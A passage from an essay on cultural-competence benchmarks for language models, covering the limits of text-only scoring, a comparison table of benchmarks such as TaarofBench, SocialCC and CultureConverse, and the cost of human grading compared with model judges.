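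Most of these losses matter little for a chatbot that people type to, since it can't see their gestures either. They matter more if a developer uses a text-only score to judge a voice assistant, or a robot that has to notice a hand over a glass.

A model can also imitate people too closely. Zhou and colleagues quote a podcast script, written by Google's NotebookLM, in which a host mentions the old films that "your grandma might watch". This would build rapport between two people, but the hosts are AI-generated and have no grandmothers. A rubric based on what a local person would say could reward such lines.

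### Depth, breadth and the price of graders

The trade-off between breadth and detail is partly a matter of budget. Tan and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks includes SocialCC, which has 3,060 human-written scenarios for 60 countries. Here is how some of the tests divide their effort:

| Test | Coverage | Material for each culture or group | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaarofBench | One system of courtesy | 450 scenes | People, with variants by GPT-4 |
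| CAB-Igbo | One people | 296 questions | A native speaker and a linguist designed and reviewed them |
| Wu and Piper | 14 countries | One story and 42 morals | People, from Wikipedia summaries |
| SocialCC | 60 countries | About 51 scenarios | People |
| NormAd | 75 countries | About 35 stories | GPT-4 Turbo, from a website |
| CultureConverse | 58 identities | About 250 conversations | Models, from Wikipedia and a list of taboos |

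CultureConverse seems to avoid the trade-off only because models wrote its conversations. It relies on 962 listed taboos for ten regions, including 52 for Brunei. It had 42 annotators for 58 identities, so at least 16 identities had no annotator of their own. The limiting factor is how much attention people who know the culture can give, and generating more conversations doesn't increase it.

Wu and Piper used one story per country to limit the cost of their survey, for which they paid a median of 15 Canadian dollars an hour. They also replaced about 12% of the morals because they suspected that people had used AI to write them.

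At that rate, if a CultureConverse conversation takes five minutes to read and rate, three graders for each would cost about 55,000 dollars per model and almost a million for all 18. Grading TaarofBench's 450 short replies, at a minute each, would cost about 340 dollars per model. Quiz makers pay local people once, to write and check the answers, but open answers need human grading again for every new model. It would be cheaper to have people grade a few hundred randomly chosen conversations from each model and use their ratings to correct the judge's. This would at least show whether GPT-5 mini still came first with human graders.
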